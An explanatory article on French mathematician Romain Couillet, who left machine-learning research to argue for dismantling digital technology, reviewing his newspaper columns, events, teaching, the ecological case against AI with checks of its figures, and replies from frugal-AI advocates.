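# Romain Couillet's French-language talks, writing and interviews on AI and ecology

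## Who Romain Couillet is and where he has spoken

Romain Couillet is a French applied mathematician and a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, where he works in the computer science laboratory, the Laboratoire d'informatique de Grenoble (LIG). He became known for his work on the mathematics of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, but gave it up in 2021. He now argues in public, mostly in French, that digital technology is helping to destroy the living world and that societies should dismantle it, including AI. Grenoble is a centre of French microelectronics and has a large, partly state-funded AI institute, so many of the people he criticises are his colleagues.

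### From random matrices to digital dismantling

According to his university web page, Couillet earned two master's degrees in 2007, then spent three years as an engineer at the chip company ST-Ericsson, working on the LTE-Advanced standard for mobile networks. During those years he also worked on a doctorate with the engineering school Supélec, finishing it in November 2010. He stayed on to teach at the school, now CentraleSupélec, and became a full professor there in January 2016.

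Couillet's subject was random matrix theory. A random matrix is a large table of numbers filled by chance, and the theory describes the regularities that appear as such tables grow. The national research centre CNRS explains in *Les matrices aléatoires* (2026) that treating the unknown details of a complex system as random makes it possible to forecast the behaviour of the whole without knowing each interaction. Couillet first applied the theory to wireless networks, the topic of a 2011 textbook he wrote with Mérouane Debbah. He later used it to predict how machine-learning methods behave on data with very many variables, where older statistical formulas go wrong.

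In January 2013, a little over two years after his doctorate, the CNRS gave Couillet its bronze medal, which by his own description usually goes to researchers five to ten years after theirs. The IEEE Communications Society, an international engineers' association, named him an outstanding young researcher that October. In April 2018 he took up a data science chair at Grenoble, and in June 2019 a second one, "LargeDATA", at MIAI, the city's AI institute. Six years later, in the newspaper column *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle*, he mocked MIAI as a project that had gathered more than a hundred million euros of public and private money.

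Couillet changed subject in 2021. That September he moved from CentraleSupélec to a post in Grenoble on "AI and society", though the short biography on the same web page says he left CentraleSupélec in 2020. In October he received the Glavieux prize for his research on random matrices in machine learning, the work he was giving up. According to the biography, he "decided in 2021 to stop working in applied mathematics". In its place he lists education about the Anthropocene (the age in which human activity reshapes the planet), low-tech, and an "ecology of dismantlement", all in preparation for a "post-industrial era". His author profile at The Conversation, a news site for academics, describes his aim more mildly as redesigning research "in applied mathematics and computer science", which suggests he wants to reform his discipline rather than leave it.

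Why he changed is harder to document. In his columns and essays from 2025 and 2026, Couillet attacks his old field at length but does not explain how he came to leave it. He comes closest to giving a motive in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?* (2021), written with Amblard and Trystram in the year of the break. The three wrote that many people in AI research admit to "dissonance cognitive" over the loss of meaning in their work and the ecological harm it does. Couillet does not say there that this describes him, though he still held the LargeDATA chair when he signed the article. They also mention the mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck, who won the Fields Medal and soon afterwards abandoned research as empty and dangerous. Couillet keeps returning to Grothendieck in what he writes and organises, and it is fair to suppose that the example mattered to him.

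His position then hardened in stages. The subtitle of the 2021 article raised the question of whether all AI research should stop at once, and the article argued that research could still turn towards modest and useful tools. A year later, *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg* (Couillet, Trystram and Ménissier, 2022), an English-language article for signal-processing engineers, called for a "drastic change in the AI paradigm". By 2025 he was telling newspaper readers that he worked on "démantèlement numérique", digital dismantling. On 20 June 2026, in *Lisez la thèse !*, an open text in defence of his doctoral student Achille Baucher, Couillet wrote that "we" must close the semiconductor factories and the data centres. He also endorsed the slogan with which Baucher had ended his thesis defence, "fermez l'IMAG !", a call to shut the building that houses the LIG and Couillet's own office.

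### Sobriety, dismantling and technocritique

Couillet shares the term digital sobriety (*sobriété numérique*), the deliberate limiting of digital equipment and services, with colleagues who want much less than he does. Berthoud, Lefèvre and Olivi (2025), researchers at the CNRS and at Inria, the national institute for digital science, take their definition from the French programme Alt-Impact in their slides *Beaucoup de verrous, peu de leviers !*. Under that definition, sobriety means questioning, individually and collectively, the need for digital products and how people use them, and designing, making and using them with regard to basic social needs and planetary limits. The aim is to reduce environmental impacts "de façon absolue" (in absolute terms). That condition separates sobriety from efficiency. If a data centre halves the electricity it uses for each calculation but then runs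 four times as many calculations, it has become more efficient, but its total consumption has doubled.

Digital dismantling (*démantèlement numérique*) goes further and means a planned withdrawal from digital infrastructure and the activities that depend on it. The idea draws on ecological redirection, a French school of thought developed by Alexandre Monnin, Emmanuel Bonnet and Diego Landivar. They hold that the ecological crisis is a lasting change in the conditions of life on Earth, not a technical problem to be solved, and that the proper response is to decide which activities to give up and then close them with care, since people depend on them in the short term.

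*A Protocol to Address Ecological Redirection for Digital Practices in Organizations*, which Girard, Rio and Martin published in 2025 with Couillet as fourth author, sets out a research protocol for organisations that want to give up some of their digital tools. A researcher first maps the organisation's "attachments", meaning whatever ties it to each tool, by preference or by constraint. The researcher watches people at work, interviews staff in different roles and sends round a questionnaire that takes at most fifteen minutes. The obstacles this may bring up range from a superior's orders ("I have no choice") to habit. A group of members, preferably fewer than twenty or thirty and ideally drawn by lot, then studies the findings, debates what to give up and plans the closures. In a primary school, the exercise would cover teaching, contact with parents and canteen registration, but not the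 children's screen use at home.

Tests of this protocol in real organisations were still to come in July 2025. Its tone is also far from that of *Lisez la thèse !*, the open text of 2026, which lists what must close but gives no procedure for deciding it. Girard and colleagues insist that an organisation's members should choose their renunciations democratically, with none imposed on them. A third term, digital de-escalation (*désescalade numérique*), falls between the two and covers practical steps to reverse the spread of digital technology. Girard and colleagues offer their protocol as a way to help with this. In a 2026 newspaper column, *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire*, Couillet describes an internship he advertised to master's students in computer science to study concrete ways of achieving it.

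Technocritique is the French name for the tradition that questions technological development itself, not only its misuse. In *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée*, an essay he wrote after the university blocked Baucher's defence, Couillet says the thesis rests on nearly a century ("près d'un siècle") of such thought. He names the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the German-born philosophers Herbert Marcuse and Günther Anders. From Anders he takes the idea of the "Promethean gap", which is that people can now build things whose consequences are too large for them to imagine. The 2021 article drew on Ivan Illich, another thinker in this tradition, for whom a "convivial" tool extends people's control over their surroundings without creating dependence or inequality. Illich's model was the bicycle, which almost anyone can repair.

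### The column in *Le Postillon*

Couillet's most regular outlet in French is a column in *Le Postillon*, a Grenoble newspaper. Its running title, "Quand on relève la tête du « guidon connecté »" ("When you look up from the 'connected handlebars'"), plays on the French idiom *la tête dans le guidon*, literally "head down over the handlebars", which describes someone too busy to see where they are going. The column describes daily life in Grenoble's computer science laboratories.

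The newspaper does not introduce the columnist by name. An instalment opens with a paragraph about "notre mathématicien" or just "R.", and the rest is in the first person. The introduction to *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA* tells readers who wonder where he finds his ideas that digital waste spills over as far as his office door and he only has to reach out a hand. His columns do start from things he comes across at work. This one begins with an Inria comic book that he picks up while the coffee machine runs. *GPT dans l'amphi* opens with a staff meeting about whether first-year students may use ChatGPT. *Aux IArmes citoyens !*, whose title works the French initials for AI into the Marseillaise, opens with the restricted-zone notices that appeared overnight on the laboratory's doors. From the anecdote he moves to project reports, budgets or press articles, and then to a general attack,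 with slang and insults along the way.

The anonymity did little to hide him. In *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire* he reports that his superiors summoned him over the Inria piece and that somebody in the conversation called the newspaper a "feuille de chou", a rag. The column also identifies most colleagues only by initials, which limits its value as evidence. Readers can look up the budget of a research project he attacks, but they have only Couillet's word for what a head of department shouted in a corridor.

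The column is hard to date because the copies on his research team's website look like drafts. Four of the five instalments named here have a question mark after the episode number, two are numbered 13, and the latest has a summary heading with nothing under it. Their contents give better clues. *Aux IArmes citoyens !* refers to Donald Trump's dismissals of scientists and dates from 2025. *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle* cites *Le Monde* of 28 October 2025, and it refers back to an attack on infantilised science in the previous issue, which sounds like the Inria piece. *Éléphants numériques* describes events on 22 January 2026. None of the five gives the date of the first instalment, though the numbering implies that there were about a dozen before the end of 2025.

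### Talks and public events

A search for French-language videos, podcasts and radio interviews with Couillet found none, so the evidence for what he says in talks is written. *AI faces planetary limits*, a set of his slides in English with no date or venue, is the only trace of a formal lecture. One slide plots the computation used to train AI systems, which doubled every two years in the field's first era and every 3.4 months in the "modern" one. The 2021 article has the same figure, so the talk may well date from about then. The second half, on "the actions", sets four tasks, "Redefine, dimension, engage and rebuild", and lists "computerless informatics & AI" among its ideas. The slides also refer to the anthropologist Philippe Descola and to Spinoza's ethics.

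The events he has helped to run in Grenoble are better documented, though only by him. His fullest account, in *Aux IArmes citoyens !*, describes an afternoon of information and debate on "l'IA et les armes" (AI and weapons) in the IMAG building. He and his fellow organisers wanted to show researchers and residents Grenoble's part in the arms trade, and to discuss better directions. They invited a journalist from the news site Blast who had returned from Ukraine, and members of the Observatoire des armements, which tracks French arms deliveries abroad. Two local groups also came. STopMicro follows the chip makers STMicroelectronics and Soitec, and the Groupe Grothendieck has studied the history of the region's military industry and its ties to research. By Couillet's count, about fifty people attended, including several researchers from the LIG and the neighbouring signal-processing laboratory,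 many students, and two men nobody seemed to know, who stayed by the entrance.

Other gatherings drew very different numbers. The organisers put up at least ten posters for a sunny afternoon event, held outside the same building, on what screens do to children. Couillet writes that only one of the 600 researchers who work inside came. About 150 people applauded Baucher at the unofficial defence of his thesis in 2026. Judging by these figures, Couillet's colleagues stay away from general discussions of digital harm, but a dispute with the university draws a crowd.

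The table lists the French-language items that are dated or can be dated. The texts are in his own words, but his later account is the only source for the events.

| Date | Title or subject | Form and place | Audience | Main claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?* | Article with two colleagues | AI researchers and industry | AI research should turn to simple tools that create no dependence | Full text |
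| 2025 or shortly before | "L'IA et les armes" | Afternoon debate, IMAG building | About 50 | Grenoble's research feeds the arms race | Account in *Aux IArmes citoyens !* |
| 2025 | *Aux IArmes citoyens !* | Column | Newspaper readers | Laboratories are accepting militarisation almost in silence | Full text |
| Undated, start of a second semester | *GPT dans l'amphi* | Column | Newspaper readers | ChatGPT exposes how empty technical teaching has become | Full text |
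| Probably 2025 | *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA* | Column | Newspaper readers | Inria has become a factory for start-ups | Full text |
| Late 2025 | *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle* | Column | Newspaper readers | AI takes the money and attention that health care needs | Full text |
| Undated, by early 2026 | Children and screens | Outdoor afternoon, IMAG building | One colleague from the building | Screens are destroying children | Account in *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire* |
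| Early 2026 | *Éléphants numériques et tours d'ivoire* | Column | Newspaper readers | University managers refuse to see the harm digital technology does | Full text |
| 20 June 2026 | *Lisez la thèse !* | Open text | Academics and public | The quarrel over Baucher distracts from what the thesis argues | Full text |
| 2026, after the blocked defence | *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée* | Essay | Academics | The scientific method needs an ethical spirit that it lacks | Full text |

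A conference on Grenoble's computer science laboratories and war, planned for 22 January 2026, is missing from the list because Couillet did not speak at it. The university banned it that morning, but others held it while he went running in the hills.

### His teaching

Couillet's most regular live audience is his students. In *Éléphants numériques*, he recounts telling the head of the computer science faculty that he teaches 30 students a 36-hour course on practical ways to back out of digital technology, and that all of them support it. They were arguing about whether the subject counts as computer science. The faculty could check the hours and class size, but the unanimous support is his own report.

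He still teaches ordinary computing to first-year students. In *GPT dans l'amphi* he describes opening the semester with a workshop where students discuss, first in pairs and then as a whole group, what they fear about the months ahead and what would reassure them. Several told him that a teacher the term before had typed their questions into ChatGPT in front of them and read out the answers, and that they wanted a teacher who knew the subject.

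He also teaches doctoral students a yearly course in scientific communication. He asks them to say who they are, why they work on their topic and what they doubt about it, whereas such courses usually train people to present results. Some of their answers appear in the newspaper. *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle* begins with two of these students, one of whom had hoped to write a thesis on ecology but accepted defence funding to work on stealth materials for combat drones.

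## The ecological case against AI, and the replies to it

Couillet's ecological case starts from the growth of digital technology's carbon footprint. In the 2021 article on convivial AI, he and his colleagues wrote that this footprint was growing by 6 to 9% a year, while emissions had to fall by 5 to 7% a year to keep global warming below 2°C. They added that AI's footprint was growing even faster, so they asked whether society gained enough from AI to justify its footprint.

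Both rates compound, although neither looks large. The table shows their effect over ten years, using an illustrative starting point in which digital technology produces 4% of all emissions.

| Yearly rates | Digital emissions after ten years | Total emissions allowed | Digital share of that total | Yearly cut needed from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital +6%, total −5% | × 1.8 | × 0.60 | 12% | 5.8% |
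| Digital +9%, total −7% | × 2.4 | × 0.48 | 20% | 8.6% |

In the worse case, digital technology would account for a fifth of what the world could still emit, and farms, homes and transport would have to cut their emissions faster to compensate. This does not show that AI research should stop, because the growth rates cover every device, network and data centre, and the article gives no separate total for AI. The starting share is also uncertain, with estimates cited by Girard and colleagues ranging from 2.1% to 3.9%. That gap equals about eight years of growth at the 8% a year they report for 2018.

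Couillet and colleagues had little evidence about AI's benefits. From several studies, they judged that its largest uses by volume were filtering messages, recommending advertisements and video surveillance. Environmental uses such as counting wildlife existed, but mostly as by-products of industrial investment. They also knew of no study showing a net gain from the promised combination of 5G, connected sensors and AI in homes, farms and cities. They concluded, without calculating it, that AI's net environmental benefit was "fortement négatif" (strongly negative). Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody had shown a benefit large enough to outweigh the environmental harm.

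### The training figures

The article's figures for AI itself concern training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Couillet and colleagues wrote that the computation needed to train a deep neural network was doubling every 3.4 months, which they gave as growth of 200% a year. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies the amount by about 11.5 in a year, whereas growth of 200% only triples it, so the error understates their point. The pace has slowed since. *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA* (Inria and its partners, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training computation for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year.

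The article puts the footprint of a single advanced model of 2020 at 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, about €130,000 of electricity at French prices, and 500 tonnes of CO2, or "le cycle de vie de 3 SUVs". Its source, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes. It compares this with about three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, at 180 tonnes each, and does not mention SUVs. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) puts the lifetime emissions of an average car, fuel included, at 126,000 pounds, or about 57 tonnes. On that basis 500 tonnes is nearly nine cars, so the SUV comparison again makes the footprint look smaller than it was. The three SUVs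 may be a misreading of the three jet trips.

Another mismatch works in the opposite direction, because the price is French but the emissions assume the average American grid, at 0.429 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. At an illustrative 0.05 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the same training run would emit about 65 tonnes. GPT-3 also had the highest emissions of the five large language models that Patterson and colleagues examined, and the other four emitted between 4 and 96 tonnes each. The 500 tonnes is a fair figure for one model trained in one place, but a poor guide to AI in general.

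Two further claims in the article are now out of date. Couillet and his co-authors said neural networks were confined to narrow tasks such as vision, games and some operations on language. They also believed progress was close to saturation, because halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computation for training. They cited Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), who analysed 1,058 research papers in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and warned that the demand for computing power would constrain progress. But Thompson and colleagues also found that this demand was growing faster than the known theoretical minimum, so large reductions might be possible.

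Those savings did come. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. AI's abilities also broadened. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. The ecological case can therefore no longer rely on a technical limit. AI is far more useful than it was in 2021, so people would lose more by giving it up and are also likely to use much more of it.

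### The "AI-ceberg" and the reuse of trained models

A year later, in the "AI-ceberg" article of 2022, Couillet, Trystram and Ménissier used a better comparison, equating 500 tonnes with 500 return trips from Paris to New York. That is one tonne per passenger, close to the 1.2 tonnes that Patterson and colleagues use for a return flight across the United States. No Tech Magazine reprinted the passage in *Artifical Intelligence and Climate Change* (2023).

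The same passage compares a training run of 1,000 megawatt-hours with the human brain, which uses about 12 kilowatt-hours a month, "a hundred thousand times less". This comparison is less fair, because a training run happens once and serves everyone who uses the model, and a brain also needs years to learn. Over twenty years, a brain uses about 2.9 megawatt-hours, which is still roughly 350 times less than the training run.

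The three authors then address an obvious objection that a model, once trained, can serve people billions of times with very little extra environmental impact. They reply that it is debatable whether AI improves human welfare at all. They add that development involves continuous trial and error, so the final training run accounts for only part of the impact, and that new algorithms push people to replace devices that still work.

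How much computing trial and error adds depends on the model. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in the logs of one of their own language projects. These jobs took about 240,000 hours of processor time, 2,000 times as much as training the model once. Patterson and colleagues reply that month-long training runs are impractical to repeat many times, and they cite a project whose exploratory work used about as much computing as its final run. For the largest models, then, trial and error may come closer to doubling the total.

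Couillet and his co-authors conceded too much when they left unchallenged the objection that using a trained model takes little energy. Patterson and colleagues report estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that use accounts for 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. Training adds little energy per use when a model is used billions of times, but those uses together make up most of the total. This strengthens the ecological case and makes it much less dependent on training figures than the 2021 and 2022 articles suggest.

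### Illich's test and the paper decision tree

Couillet would still object to AI if it ran on clean electricity, because Illich's test also covers whether a tool leaves people dependent or unequal. Couillet and colleagues treat the test as a "ligne rouge" (red line) that moves with circumstances. A tool may be acceptable where resources are plentiful but not when they run short, so fewer tools pass as the ecological crisis worsens. In his undated slides, Couillet compares bicycles, at 2 kilowatt-hours per 100 passenger-kilometres, with cars, at 80. Both extend how far people can travel, but the car ties them to oil and to places that cars can reach. He argues that AI fails in a similar way, because it makes decisions quickly but takes know-how and decision-making away from people.

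Couillet and colleagues say in the "AI-ceberg" article that deep learning has gained a "radical monopoly", Illich's term for a tool so dominant that it changes the rules for everybody. They say research funding calls, conferences and job offers have shifted to deep learning, crowding out most other methods.

The test rules out too much. The slides list modern science, the Western health and school systems, and the private car as not convivial. A reader who wants to keep hospitals will need a way to weigh a tool's benefits against the dependence it creates, and the test doesn't provide one. The 2021 article acknowledges that research has allowed many people to survive diseases that were once incurable, but it replies only that a tool becomes counterproductive beyond the red line, which it admits is hard to draw.

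Its best example is the work of a team led by the doctor Valérie d'Acremont, which wanted to improve the diagnosis of sick children in parts of Tanzania with no health professionals and no electricity. The team collected data locally, ran a range of learning algorithms on them and kept the one whose reasoning was easiest to explain. They used it to draw up a decision tree, a chain of simple questions leading to a diagnosis, that staff could follow on paper. According to Couillet and colleagues, neural networks did no better on this problem and were too hard to explain to be acceptable. In his slides, Couillet adds an intermediate stage, when the tree ran on tablets. Mortality was already low at that stage, but the tablets were useless without power and contained rare metals "extracted from mines by other children".

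From this they sketched a new direction for AI research, in which decision trees and well-understood statistical methods such as logistic regression would replace deep learning. These methods need little data, run on an ordinary laptop and make sense to more people. The machine would help people understand a system, and eventually they would no longer need the machine. The article ends on this hope with "Pourquoi pas?" (why not?).

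The example shows that AI can produce something that works without a computer. It is thin medical evidence, because both accounts cite a recorded lecture by d'Acremont and give no mortality figures. The approach also suits problems with a short list of questions and stable answers, and the team would need its computers again for a new disease. The authors themselves warned that the idea of using high-tech tools to develop low-tech ones is already used as an excuse for green growth.

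### From "Pourquoi pas?" to closing the factories

Even in 2021, Couillet and colleagues found it hard to justify developing more expertise in deep neural networks or the power-hungry hardware behind them. But they did not want to throw away what existed, and would have kept trained networks that could run on light equipment. Couillet is harsher in his slides, which are probably from about the same time. He calls high technology "zombie" technology and the hope placed in "more efficiency" a "fateful illusion", though he still leaves room for "minimalistic digital". By 2022 he and his co-authors were writing of "the anticipated collapse of civilization as we know it". In the calmer 2025 protocol, Girard and colleagues write that not all activities should close.

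The open text of June 2026 calls for the closure of chip factories and data centres, and no longer leaves room for a greener digital technology. Couillet dismisses that idea with a line from Baucher's thesis, that one does not change direction by staying on the digital train. His reasons have also changed. He names Congolese miners, employees of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and children addicted to screens, and calls opposition "un devoir moral et vital" (a moral and vital duty), but gives no figures for energy or carbon. Closing the chip factories would also end his earlier programme, because nobody could replace the laptops that its simple methods of 2021 ran on.

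Some of this change may come from the kind of text, since Couillet shared responsibility for the 2021 article with Amblard and Trystram but wrote the 2026 piece alone, during a dispute. Still, the decisive change came earlier, when he began to regard efficiency as an illusion, which left him little reason to work on more efficient AI.

### The case for frugal AI

Trystram, who signed both early articles, took a different direction. According to CNRS News, his research moved from computing speed towards cutting the energy use of digital technology and machine learning, in particular through edge computing, which processes data near their source instead of in a distant data centre. He was also one of many contributors to the position paper that Inria and its partners, two French government bodies, published for the AI summit of February 2025. The paper makes the fullest case for AI designed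 to use less computation, energy and data, known as frugal AI, a phrase Couillet calls an oxymoron.

The paper's main argument is that building larger AI systems is often wasteful. On several benchmarks, including medical image analysis and object detection, performance tends to fall as systems grow. Small language models with a few billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) now perform well. Developers could therefore build smaller tools for particular tasks, choose better data rather than more, and build in expert knowledge. Researchers pursue size partly because their benchmarks reward general performance, so Inria and its partners want new benchmarks, as well as labels that would show buyers which models are frugal. They consider giving up AI altogether unrealistic.

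They agree with Couillet more than one might expect. Large systems are so expensive, they write, that their owners favour applications that bring in money over those that serve the common good. Running AI on phones would reduce the load on data centres but could make older phones obsolete, as the "AI-ceberg" article had warned. Generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030, though reuse and recycling might avoid 16 to 86% of this. Polytechnique Insights' *Is AI doomed to be an energy drain?* quotes a researcher who wants models that people can run locally but notes that models with billions of parameters need more memory than a smartphone has.

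The other half of the case is that AI can help the environment. Inria and its partners point to major advances in climate modelling, where researchers combine physical simulations with learning from satellite and sensor data. They also list smart electricity grids, transport planning and decision tools for farmers. These uses are plausible, and some may prevent far more environmental harm than they cause. But the paper acknowledges that few quantitative results are available yet, almost four years after Couillet complained that nobody had measured a net benefit. The paper was not written by sceptics. Its contributors included staff from Google, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, though contributors did not have to endorse every part.

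### Ecological redirection as a way of choosing

The 2025 protocol offers an alternative to both greener AI and complete closure. Its premise is that nobody should assume technical progress alone can bring societies back within planetary limits.

Girard and colleagues place each of an organisation's digital tools on a graph, with its environmental impact on one axis and people's attachment to it on the other. The group making the decisions starts with the most harmful tools. For each function, it can block a new technology, give up a tool, go back to doing a task without digital tools, or substitute something else. It seeks consensus and votes if it finds none. In their imaginary primary school, an application for pupils with dyslexia has a small footprint and matters a great deal to the children who use it, so giving it up "would not be acceptable". A rule against all digital technology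 would not distinguish this application from tools that do more harm or matter less to people.

This is the best argument for redirection. It lets people treat a dyslexia aid and an advertising system differently, which an average figure for AI does not allow. There is no evidence yet that it works. When the researchers published the protocol, they had begun trials in an eco-village that used little digital technology and a town hall that used a lot, but both were still at the survey stage. They planned to count devices, digital services and screen time afterwards. They doubted that such a short exercise would fully redirect an organisation, but hoped it would serve as "a foot in the door". People are often unaware of what they depend on until they lose it. A town hall can decide to use fewer tablets, but the protocol has no procedure for a society to decide to close a chip factory.

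### Whether efficiency can outrun use

Couillet and the advocates of frugal AI disagree mainly about whether savings and selective use can outpace the growth in use. In a formula from Patterson and colleagues, a model's emissions equal the energy used in training plus the number of queries times the energy per query, all multiplied by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. If training takes 10% of the energy and use takes 90%, a new version that needs twice the energy to train but 20% less per query lowers the total by 8%. If the cheaper service then attracts just over 11% more queries, the saving disappears.

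Economists call this a rebound effect, and they call the extreme case, in which total consumption rises, the Jevons paradox. In the slides *Avenir du numérique + IA*, the Grenoble computer scientist Maraninchi (2025) recalls the original example from 1865, in which better technology increased Britain's coal consumption instead of reducing it. AI companies have the same incentive. Patterson and colleagues give a business reason for each saving they recommend, and cheaper computing also attracts more customers.

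For most of the 2010s, efficiency gains nearly kept pace with the growth in data centres' computing capacity. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* that found that data centres' electricity use had risen by only 6% since 2010 while their computing capacity had grown by 550%, so energy per unit of capacity fell by more than four-fifths. This is the best evidence against calling efficiency an illusion. But Couillet asks for consumption to fall, and it still rose over this period, which was before the boom in generative AI.

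More recent figures give his side more support. In early 2025 Inria and its partners put data centres' share of electricity use at only 2 to 4% in the United States, China and the European Union, but at more than 20% in Ireland and more than 10% in at least five American states. They add that AI is developing much faster than renewable power. Their claim that the energy needed for training rose 750-fold in two years deserves little weight, because the growth in computation they cite elsewhere implies a rise of only 16- to 25-fold over two years, and any gain in efficiency would make it smaller.

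Epoch AI's estimate that cost falls 13-fold each year supports the opposite conclusion. If energy per task fell as fast, AI use could grow twelvefold each year and total electricity use would still drop by about 8%. But prices also cover chips, salaries and profit, so they can fall without an equal fall in energy use. The estimate also assumes tasks of fixed difficulty, while users move on to longer and harder tasks as models improve.

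Settling the matter would take several years of audited figures from the companies on electricity use, the carbon intensity of each site, emissions from making the hardware, and the volume of work done. Inria and its partners note that data on the size and use of AI systems are often not public. If total emissions fell while use grew, the case for frugal AI would be strong. Environmental applications need a separate test that compares a farm or a power grid with and without the AI and counts the AI's own footprint.

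If emissions kept rising despite better efficiency, that would justify limits on use, such as a cap on the electricity that data centres may draw. To justify dismantling the infrastructure, one would also have to argue that such limits would not hold as long as it exists. Girard and colleagues describe "ratchet effects" that make technologies hard to reverse, and they planned to study them in the eco-village and the town hall. Couillet's objections about mines, factory work and children's screens would remain even if every data centre ran on clean power.

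## What he says research and teaching should become

Couillet demands that the chip factories close, and he follows Alexandre Grothendieck on what computer scientists should do instead. Grothendieck left his research institute in 1970 because it took military money. That December, in a public discussion in Paris, he asked whether scientists should go on doing research at all. An activist bulletin later printed the exchange as *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* (Grothendieck, 1971). He also gave a lecture with the same title to hundreds of physicists and technicians at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory (Grothendieck, 1972). *Allons-nous continuer la recherche ?*, by the Grenoble technocritique group Pièces et main d'œuvre, expands the question to include why scientists do research and what use it is to society.

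In *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée*, Couillet writes that the only relevant question in a computer science laboratory is "bordel, qu'est-ce qu'on fout là ?!" (roughly, "what the hell are we doing here?"). His answer in *Lisez la thèse !* is that researchers are publishing for the sake of publishing. He describes them tinkering with algorithms, presenting the paper in the Bahamas, then tinkering again and presenting the next one in the Canaries.

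Grothendieck did not go as far as "fermez l'IMAG !". In a correction to an interview about him, the mathematician Laurent Lafforgue points out that Grothendieck radically opposed military uses of science, but no known text of his urges colleagues to stop doing mathematics. Grothendieck's 1972 title was a question, and Couillet, who has kept the kind of post Grothendieck gave up, answers it for his whole discipline.

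### Inria's start-ups

*Les STIP-Tease indécents de l'INRIA* discusses a comic book that celebrates the winners of an innovative ideas contest run by Inria's technology-transfer office. One team thought of a phone app that models a home and advises its occupants how to keep cool, for example by closing the shutters when the sun is on the windows. Couillet remarks that this took three doctorates. He concludes that Inria has become a start-up factory in just a few years.

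Couillet is right about the direction Inria has taken. The national evaluation agency, Hcéres, found that between 2019 and 2023 Inria deliberately turned its technology transfer towards French industry and the creation of start-ups. In February 2023, 635 people signed a staff petition, *Sauver l'INRIA !* (2023), complaining that the chief executive presented the institute above all as "le bras armé de l'État" (the strong arm of the state), with digital sovereignty as its first mission. But the practice of creating start-ups is older than Couillet suggests. *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)* (Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2018), a government audit, reports 142 companies created since 1977, of which 72 were still active.

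Couillet's main evidence is a count of the 74 start-ups born between 2010 and 2019, for which he gives no source.

| Outcome | Start-ups | Share of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Struck off the register or in receivership | 31 | 42% |
| Economically unviable | 16 | 22% |
| No published accounts | 16 | 22% |
| Viable | 11 | 15% |

He calls this "85 % d'échec" (85% failure), a figure that counts every company that keeps its accounts private as a failure. The 47 known failures are 64% of all 74 companies and 81% of the 58 with known results. If his categories are sound, the true rate is between 64% and his figure of 85%.

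The categories are also doubtful. A company in receivership may still be trading, and one may have left the register because a larger firm bought it. The research ministry, MESR, found that young technology companies survive and are bought by other firms more often than comparable businesses. Couillet does not define "unviable". If he means loss-making, that is normal for companies of this age. In *Les startups, tissu industriel de demain ?*, Lignau (2024) found that more than half of the French start-ups created in 2016 were losing money after five years.

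Survival is easier to compare. The table compares his count with figures from the statistics office Insee; Baillot (2025), *Businesses created in 2018*; the 2018 audit; and a CNRS press pack (2020).

| Companies | Age | Still active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inria start-ups, 2010–2019 | Mixed, up to about 15 years | 58% (not struck off or in receivership) | Couillet's count |
| Inria companies, 1998–2007 | 5 years | 76% | Lartail and colleagues |
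| Innovative French companies, 1998–2007 | 5 years | 85% | Lartail and colleagues |
| French businesses created in early 2018 | 5 years | 69% | Baillot |
| French companies in general | 9 years | Nearly 60% | Insee |
| Start-ups from CNRS laboratories, 2002–2007 | 13 years | 62% | CNRS |

On his own figures, then, Inria's start-ups last about as long as ordinary French companies. That is a mediocre result for projects that get public help, and Boissin, Tarillon and Grazzini (2018) give him some support on this point. In *Les trajectoires de croissance sur une période de 5 ans*, they followed young companies backed by the research ministry and came to question how well French public support works. But his figures fall far short of 85% failure. He also complains that none of the 74 became a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion dollars, but by 2020 no French research laboratory had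 directly produced one.

Couillet also says, again without a source, that the effort has wasted hundreds of millions of euros of public money. Lartail and colleagues list about €4 million for technology-transfer projects from 2013 to 2017. That total excludes most of the research behind the companies, outside subsidies and all spending since the 2018 push. The full cost must therefore be higher, but nobody can check his figure.

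The failure rate is an odd argument for him to use, since he would presumably object more if most of these companies had thrived. His argument depends on who gains and who loses, and his Grenoble colleague Sophie Quinton (2026) gives a better example in *La science non faite de l'informatique dans l'Anthropocène*. Drawing on the philosopher Langdon Winner, she describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the 1940s, along with tougher tomatoes to suit it. Only large farms could afford the machine. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone by the end of the 1970s, while the harvest grew. Farm workers' lawyers sued the university for spending taxpayers' money on a few private interests.

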